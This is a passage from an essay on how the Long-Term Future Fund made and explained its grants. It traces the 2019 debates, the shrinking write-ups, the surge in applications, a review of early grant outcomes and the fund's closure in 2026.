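Habryka replied that he had been only one of five voters and that others on the committee knew more about policy. He had also read about six of GCRI's papers for the review. He and Baum disagreed more about the purpose of the research. Habryka wanted work on what he saw as the basic confusions about global catastrophic risk, and his rough test was whether it would help the best people at FHI, MIRI and Open Philanthropy make better decisions. Baum thought much of GCRI's work already dealt with fundamental questions, and said the institute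 had no funding to tailor its research to those organisations. A specialist could have judged whether a paper on nuclear war was sound, but could not have settled whether the fund should adopt Habryka's test.

Specialists may also disagree too widely for a fund to simply adopt their verdict. David Denkenberger, another unsuccessful applicant, studies how to feed people after a disaster that blocks sunlight or shuts down industry. He reported asking eight researchers to compare the value of spending on his work with that of spending on AI safety. Their answers differed by a factor of nearly 10,000. Denkenberger had a stake in the result, but a spread that wide would still leave a fund manager to decide whose judgment to trust.

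### Proposals to mix the methods

During the Long-Term Future Fund's question session in 2020, a commenter who seems to have been the forum user Linch asked whether the managers had become too cautious. He had found almost nothing to object to in that year's grants. This worried him because donors gave to the fund partly so that it could find opportunities they could not judge themselves. Many of the April 2019 grants had looked suspicious to him at the time, but he had since come to think that quite a few were good.

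He favoured a fixed split like the one at Open Philanthropy. As he described it, half of a grantmaker's budget there went to grants that its leader, Holden Karnofsky, and main donor, Cari Tuna, clearly supported. Another 40 percent could go to grants they could imagine supporting if they knew more, and up to 10 percent was at the grantmaker's discretion. The fund was giving out about $500,000 per round, so a 10 percent share would have been about $50,000, enough for one or two typical grants to individuals. That would have given the managers much less freedom than the 15 percent shares they had given one another in April 2019. Linch was open to a somewhat bolder split than Open Philanthropy's.

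Adam Gleave, an AI researcher who had joined the committee, defended giving reasons that outsiders could follow. He thought such reasons made the fund more accountable, and that without them, donors who knew less than the managers would reasonably give less. He said the fund could be split in two, with one part relying on the managers' judgment and the other making safer grants that were easier to explain, so that donors could choose between them. Habryka agreed that there had been pressure towards lower-risk grants and thought it had greatly reduced the fund's expected value. He particularly regretted that Zhu had left.

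Vollmer also thought the fund might be slightly too cautious, and said that a split was tentatively planned. He expected the easily explained fund to support mostly established organisations, many of which Open Philanthropy also supported. If donors gave such an organisation $100,000 and Open Philanthropy then reduced its own grant by the same amount, the organisation would gain nothing and the donors would in effect have added to Open Philanthropy's budget. One commenter feared that this would mislead donors, and Vollmer proposed telling them about it openly.

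Both proposals concerned how far donors or senior colleagues should trust a fund manager. Neither addressed when the manager should trust a referee, and a fund based on judgment could still have made the Turner grant, where Habryka set his own judgment aside. Gleave suggested that the managers review the past grants on which their scores had differed most, to see whether it had been better to seek agreement or to back whatever one of them was excited about.

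## Responses to the long reports and later changes at the fund

Readers left more than 180 comments on the April 2019 report. Many were about particular grants, such as the olympiad books, but people also argued about whether the fund should publish reports like this at all.

One commenter found the Long-Term Future Fund's report more transparent and informative than a typical GiveWell report. Another disagreed with some of the decisions but thought much better of the fund after reading Habryka's explanations. The second response suggests that detailed explanations can improve someone's opinion of the fund even if they disagree with some of its decisions, which matters because donors have to trust the fund's managers.

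The commenter who made the comparison with GiveWell also warned that Habryka now had to defend every one of his write-ups against quibbles and occasional rudeness, which was a strong reason not to write such reports again. Another commenter predicted that the tone would discourage people from becoming grantmakers, and even more from publishing their reasons or answering questions about them. Grantees might also refuse to let the fund discuss them in public.

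Someone who was thinking of applying to the fund disagreed, arguing that nobody improves without criticism and that people with so much influence over the movement need to hear all of it, even when it is made in bad faith. The reply was that a post with over 100 comments probably needed better feedback more than additional feedback. Habryka wanted readers to feel free to share their gut reactions, because a sound objection can be hard to turn into a concrete proposal.

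After the discussion died down, a commenter asked Habryka what he thought of it and whether he could keep writing and answering questions at this length. He said he was "quite happy with the reception" and that the conversations had turned out well. He was short of time and put off a longer answer, so he did not say whether he could keep this up.

Habryka's exchange with the EA Hotel is a good example of what a grantmaker can gain by giving reasons. The hotel, in Blackpool, England, housed people almost for free while they worked on the movement's projects. Habryka liked it as a safety net for people who take risks, but thought its founders had been too eager for press coverage. Greg, who ran it, replied that *The Economist* had published its article against his wishes. He said a reporter from *The Times* had then booked a phone call but turned up at the door instead, and that he had since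 refused about 20 requests. Habryka concluded that his own criticism was mostly false. But the two had first exchanged these views by email, so a fund could get the same benefit by explaining its decisions to applicants privately.

One commenter tried to measure how useful the round had been by counting the grants that neither individual donors nor large foundations would have found. He counted 20 out of 23, worth $673,150 in total, or 16 if he left out four that other readers had questioned. But he assumed that nobody else would have funded these projects, and private donors later paid for two of the 20, the olympiad books and Lauren Lee's project. Those donors may have heard of the projects through the fund.

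### The write-ups get shorter

In November 2019 the fund made 15 grants worth about $470,000. Habryka wrote all the explanations, most of them only a paragraph or two. He said in the fund's report that the managers had been busy restructuring the fund, discussing its scope and coordinating fundraising. He planned to publish longer explanations in a few weeks.

At least 10 of the 15 entries cite testimonials or referees. Habryka recommended $10,000 for Joe Collman to study AI safety under the researcher David Krueger, mostly because of referrals and testimonials. He trusted Krueger largely because Krueger had worked with other people he trusted, so his confidence in Collman depended on a chain of other people's judgments. The AI Safety Camp received a third grant, of $29,000. After the mix-up over feedback in August, Habryka had said he would investigate the camp for much longer before funding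 it again. He now reported that he had contacted more former participants and that they were positive on the whole, but his entry is too short to show how much more he had investigated.

The shorter format may make the fund look more dependent on referees than it was. A manager can mention a good reference in one sentence but may need a page to explain how a project would work, so if he has to cut the entry to a paragraph, he will probably keep the reference.

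The longer explanations Habryka had promised in November had still not appeared by the next round, and they seem never to have come out. On the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020) page, he said the pandemic had disrupted his plans. He had also decided to spend less time on the fund because he was less excited about how much more good it could do, and he hoped to explain why later. He put the chance that he would write longer explanations for that round or the next at about 40 percent.

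In his shorter entries, he still relied sometimes on other people's assessments and sometimes on his own. He recommended $40,000 for Tushant Jha, who wanted to visit research organisations, mostly because of strong references and a few conversations. For the forecasting site Metaculus, which received $65,000, he relied much more on his own judgment. He had used the site more since the first grant and preferred its questions to a rival's. Metaculus had also found a full-time leader, which he had earlier said it needed.

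The fund resumed publishing long explanations in the spring of 2021, under a new team. Asya Bergal was now chair, Adam Gleave and Habryka were the other regular managers, and three guest managers worked under supervision. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) page includes roughly 800 words by Gleave on a grant of up to $200,000 for Krueger's new laboratory at Cambridge. Gleave thought that students trained in a laboratory focused on AI safety would save six months to a year of reading after they graduated. He worried that Krueger might spend the money on students the fund would not have chosen. Although Gleave reasoned independently about the grant, he left the choice of students to Krueger, who had good reason to pick able ones, because he doubted that the fund could pick them better.

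In the same report, Gleave estimated the cost per extra hour of research from a grant to an anonymous doctoral student. He expected an extra $20,000 a year to free 2 to 8 hours a week for research, or about $50 to $200 an hour. He would be very excited to pay $50 for an hour of a typical junior safety researcher's time, would lean towards paying $100, and would lean against paying $200. Readers who disagree with his figures can substitute their own and see whether the grant still looks worthwhile, which is much harder with a testimonial.

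The fund's December 2021 report, which covered grants paid out from August to December, did not come out until August 2022. Bergal explained in it that the managers had more grants to write up and little time. Some entries gave no explanation beyond a description of the project, including the one for a $121,672 grant for a doctorate in public policy. Habryka had written about 1,000 words defending the grant for the olympiad books, which was less than a quarter of that amount.

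When a reader asked why the report was so late, Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, said writing reports took time away from making grants. He also thought the fund had less duty to be transparent because much of its money now came from Open Philanthropy. That second reason doesn't cover the small donors and rejected applicants who had used the reports, since they usually can't question the managers directly as a large foundation can.

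### More applications than the managers could discuss

Bergal joined the fund in June 2020 and became chair in February 2021. She replaced its three rounds a year with a system that let people apply at any time. In 2020, the fund received 211 applications and made 34 grants, worth about $1.3 million. From March 2022 to March 2023, it received 878 applications, roughly four times as many, and made 263 grants, almost eight times as many, worth about $9.1 million.

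The managers were still mostly part-time, usually working 3 to 10 hours a week. If nine managers each worked 6 hours a week for 50 weeks, they would have had 2,700 hours in total, or about three hours per application. Habryka had estimated in 2019 that a manager needed at least five extra hours to vet a stranger. The managers could reject some applications quickly and already knew some of the applicants, but they had little time left to build detailed models of unfamiliar projects.

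When Bergal announced in 2023 that she would step down, she thought the fund had become slow and unreliable, and accepted a fair share of the blame. Its median response time was 29 days, but some applicants had waited far longer. Part-time managers found it hard to track a separate deadline for each application. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had been major donors to the movement, then led to more applications and left less money for grants.

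In April 2019 the managers discussed on video calls every application that at least one of them liked. By 2023 a single manager investigated most applications and the chair checked the result, so fewer colleagues were there to question a manager's decision, whether it relied on their own judgment or on a referee. Bergal regretted that the managers now talked to each other so little.

She had also stopped requiring detailed reports and let grantees opt out of public reporting. She thought the reports helped people outside the fund understand its work, but she cared more about making good grants, and some good applicants wanted privacy. She had hoped that managers would publish explanations voluntarily, and later thought it obvious that they needed encouragement. She saw no particular reason to think that the grants had got worse. A former manager was more worried, and disliked a system in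 which money moved mainly within existing social circles with little supervision. This manager wanted the fund to hire people with more time, even if they had less expertise.

*April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covered 327 grants made over 16 months. The fund left 52 of the grantees, who received $1.41 million, out of its public reports at their request. Only a small selection of grants had long write-ups. In one of these, Habryka recommended $220,000 for another year of Alex Turner's research, a follow-up to one of the best-known grants of 2019. He still disagreed strongly with Turner's choice of research directions, but thought the grants to Turner were probably among the best the fund had made in recent years. Turner had found out more than Habryka expected, and Habryka thought it more important to reward work that proved him partly wrong than work whose effects he could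 already predict.

Habryka had needed other researchers' enthusiasm to recommend Turner in 2019, but now he could point to Turner's record, which he had assessed himself. His later verdict suggests he was right to set his doubts aside, though nobody independent had checked that verdict. In the same report he said he was "substantially deferring" to others on Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who received $100,000 for research on the theory of learning machines. He had found nobody who could explain her work to him simply, so he relied on references and on the understanding she showed in online discussions.

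Linchuan Zhang, who had joined the fund in 2022, tried a different way of explaining a grant to Manifold Markets, a site where people bet play money on future events. He published his notes from March 2022, when he recommended $200,000, alongside his thoughts from June 2023. He had backed the three engineers more than their idea. They had worked as quickly as he hoped, but he had become less sure that the grant was worth its cost because money was now scarcer. Such a comparison lets readers see whether a manager's expectations came true, which even a long write-up cannot show when the grant is made.

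The following report covered 141 grants and had six detailed write-ups, all written by Zhang and reviewed by the managers who had investigated the grants. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *May 2023 to March 2024*, described a general policy of leaning towards a grant if one manager was very excited and the others were neutral. This policy resembled the 15 percent shares of April 2019. The managers also voted on disputed cases. One application, for $99,330 to a group that maintained websites about AI safety, passed with strong support from the manager who had investigated it, although two others thought it fell short.

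Zhang also described a $17,000 grant for anonymous research on the security of new biotechnology. He had to defer to advisers more than he liked, much as Habryka had in biosecurity in 2019. He asked an academic for a frank opinion, then went over the academic's reasoning with a biosecurity researcher who worked outside academia. Checking an adviser's reasoning protects better against an information cascade than collecting a second endorsement does.

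Another argument from 2024 was that grants with a median of about $33,000 could not get the depth of analysis that GiveWell gives its charities. Habryka had earlier estimated that GiveWell spent an hour of staff time for every $1,000 granted. Even at that rate, the fund would have spent about 5,400 hours on the $5.4 million it paid out in this period, or only about six and a half hours on each of the 825 applications.

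| Report | Grants | Total | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | 23 | $923,150 | Two sentences to several pages |
| November 2019 | 15 | About $470,000 | Mostly one or two paragraphs |
| April 2020 | 12 | $552,900 | One to several paragraphs |
| May 2021 | 27 | $1.65 million | Many of them very detailed |
| December 2021 | 34 | $2.08 million | One line to several paragraphs |
| April 2023 | 327 | $12.2 million | Long for a small selection |
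| March 2024 | 141 | $5.4 million | Six selected grants |

The total for April 2020 is the sum of the listed grants, although the page itself gives $488,350.

The managers said they wrote less because of other work, the pandemic, the number of grants, and Bergal's preference for spending time on grants rather than reports. None of these reasons involves hostile readers. Commenters predicted in 2019 that rudeness would discourage long reports, and they may have been right about some managers, but this is a guess. Habryka's reduced role probably contributed, since he had written most of the long entries in 2019. It can't be the whole explanation, because the detailed reports of 2021 came after he had decided to cut back.

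### What became of the early grants

Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, looked for results from the grants of November 2018 and April 2019. Ozzie Gooen, who had received a grant in the April round and was later a guest manager, suggested the project. Sempere searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for each grantee, without consulting many other people. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of perceived conflicts of interest, and rated the other 23:

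| Outcome | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48 percent, did at least as well as expected. Leaving out the six with very little information raises the share to 65 percent. Sempere spoke of a success rate of 30 to 40 percent, which he found disappointing at first, though he thought it might be about right for a fund that took risks. The missing information matters because those six grants received more than a third of the money. When Sempere followed up on some grantees who had seemed to produce nothing, he found they had done work that was unpublished or hard to find.

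Sempere published only two of his individual assessments, partly because a mistaken negative review could hurt someone. One was of a grant to Robert Miles, whose videos had averaged about 20,000 views each before the grant. The nine videos he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but could not tell whether the videos had led anybody to work on AI safety. The other was of a $50,000 grant to a community centre in Moscow. Its organiser said the grant had kept the centre open until 2020, when it began to support itself. Sempere relied heavily on that account in rating the grant as successful as expected.

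The review can't show whether managers chose better by using their own models or by deferring. Sempere did not sort the grants by how managers had decided on them, and an outsider cannot do so without the private ratings. Even with those ratings, the groups would be very small. Suppose managers used their own models to choose 10 of the 17 grants with a clear result and deferred on the other 7, and that seven of the 10 and four of the 7 succeeded. The success rates would be 70 and 57 percent, but one more success among the deferred grants would raise their rate to 71 percent.

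Sempere found that people who had already done the kind of work they applied to do were considerably more successful. A manager can check an applicant's past work without a theory of the project or a trusted referee, but a fund that relied too heavily on past work would rarely support beginners.

### The fund closes

EA Funds became part of CEA again in mid-2025. By then Parikh was leading the Long-Term Future Fund, and Habryka was still one of its managers. In August 2026 Parikh, Habryka and their colleagues decided to close the fund. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (Lundin, 2026) gives the Long-Term Future Fund's lifetime total as more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million.

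Parikh gave his reasons in the Long-Term Future Fund's closing announcement, and stressed that other managers might not share all of them. Like Habryka, he thought that full-time grantmakers do too little research or organisation-building to develop a deep understanding of a field. Without that understanding, they find it hard to back a promising idea that others overlook. The fund had therefore relied on people who mostly did other work, but those people now had more valuable things to do. Parikh also said that some of the grants he was most excited about created legal or reputational risks for CEA, so he had begun to limit which grants he considered.

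The managers divided the remaining money, about $3.7 million, between two successor funds with quite different approaches to grantmaking. About a quarter went to the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds set up under Lowe Lundin. Lundin works on it full time and is hiring a full-time colleague, partly so that applicants get quick and reliable answers. The new fund plans to publish quarterly reports with write-ups of representative grants, starting before the end of 2026. Parikh advises it.

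The outgoing managers kept control of the other three quarters, to spend on existing applications and through Habryka's new platform, Lightcone Commons. On the platform, donors can fund projects directly or choose which evaluators to follow, as in the system Habryka had helped build for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If two donors want to support the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose a donor with $3 million wants to give a project up to $100,000, and a donor with $1 million wants to give up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 into $75,000 and $25,000, and the second donor pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

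Habryka advises donors to set aside about 10 hours if they plan to rely on evaluators they don't yet know, and about 50 hours if they want to judge the projects themselves. A donor who brings a trusted evaluator may need only two or three hours. Donors on the platform can read almost all the evaluations and follow the evaluators' debates, but the public can't. Evaluators receive 2 percent of the money given on their advice, which rewards them for persuading donors as well as for being right.

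Habryka and Parikh are both evaluators on the platform. Lightcone waived its fees on the old fund's money to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A reader of the closing announcement supported the arrangement but said a bigger problem than fees was that, in such a small field, the evaluators would often be judging friends and former colleagues.

The managers did not hand over the fund's name, because Parikh thought its record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people. Giving What We Can, a charity that recommends funds to donors, had relied on the Long-Term Future Fund since 2023. In *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026), it similarly concluded that donors could not use its old evaluation to decide whether to trust the new team. It plans to evaluate the Transformative AI Fund in early 2027, when there should be some grants to examine.
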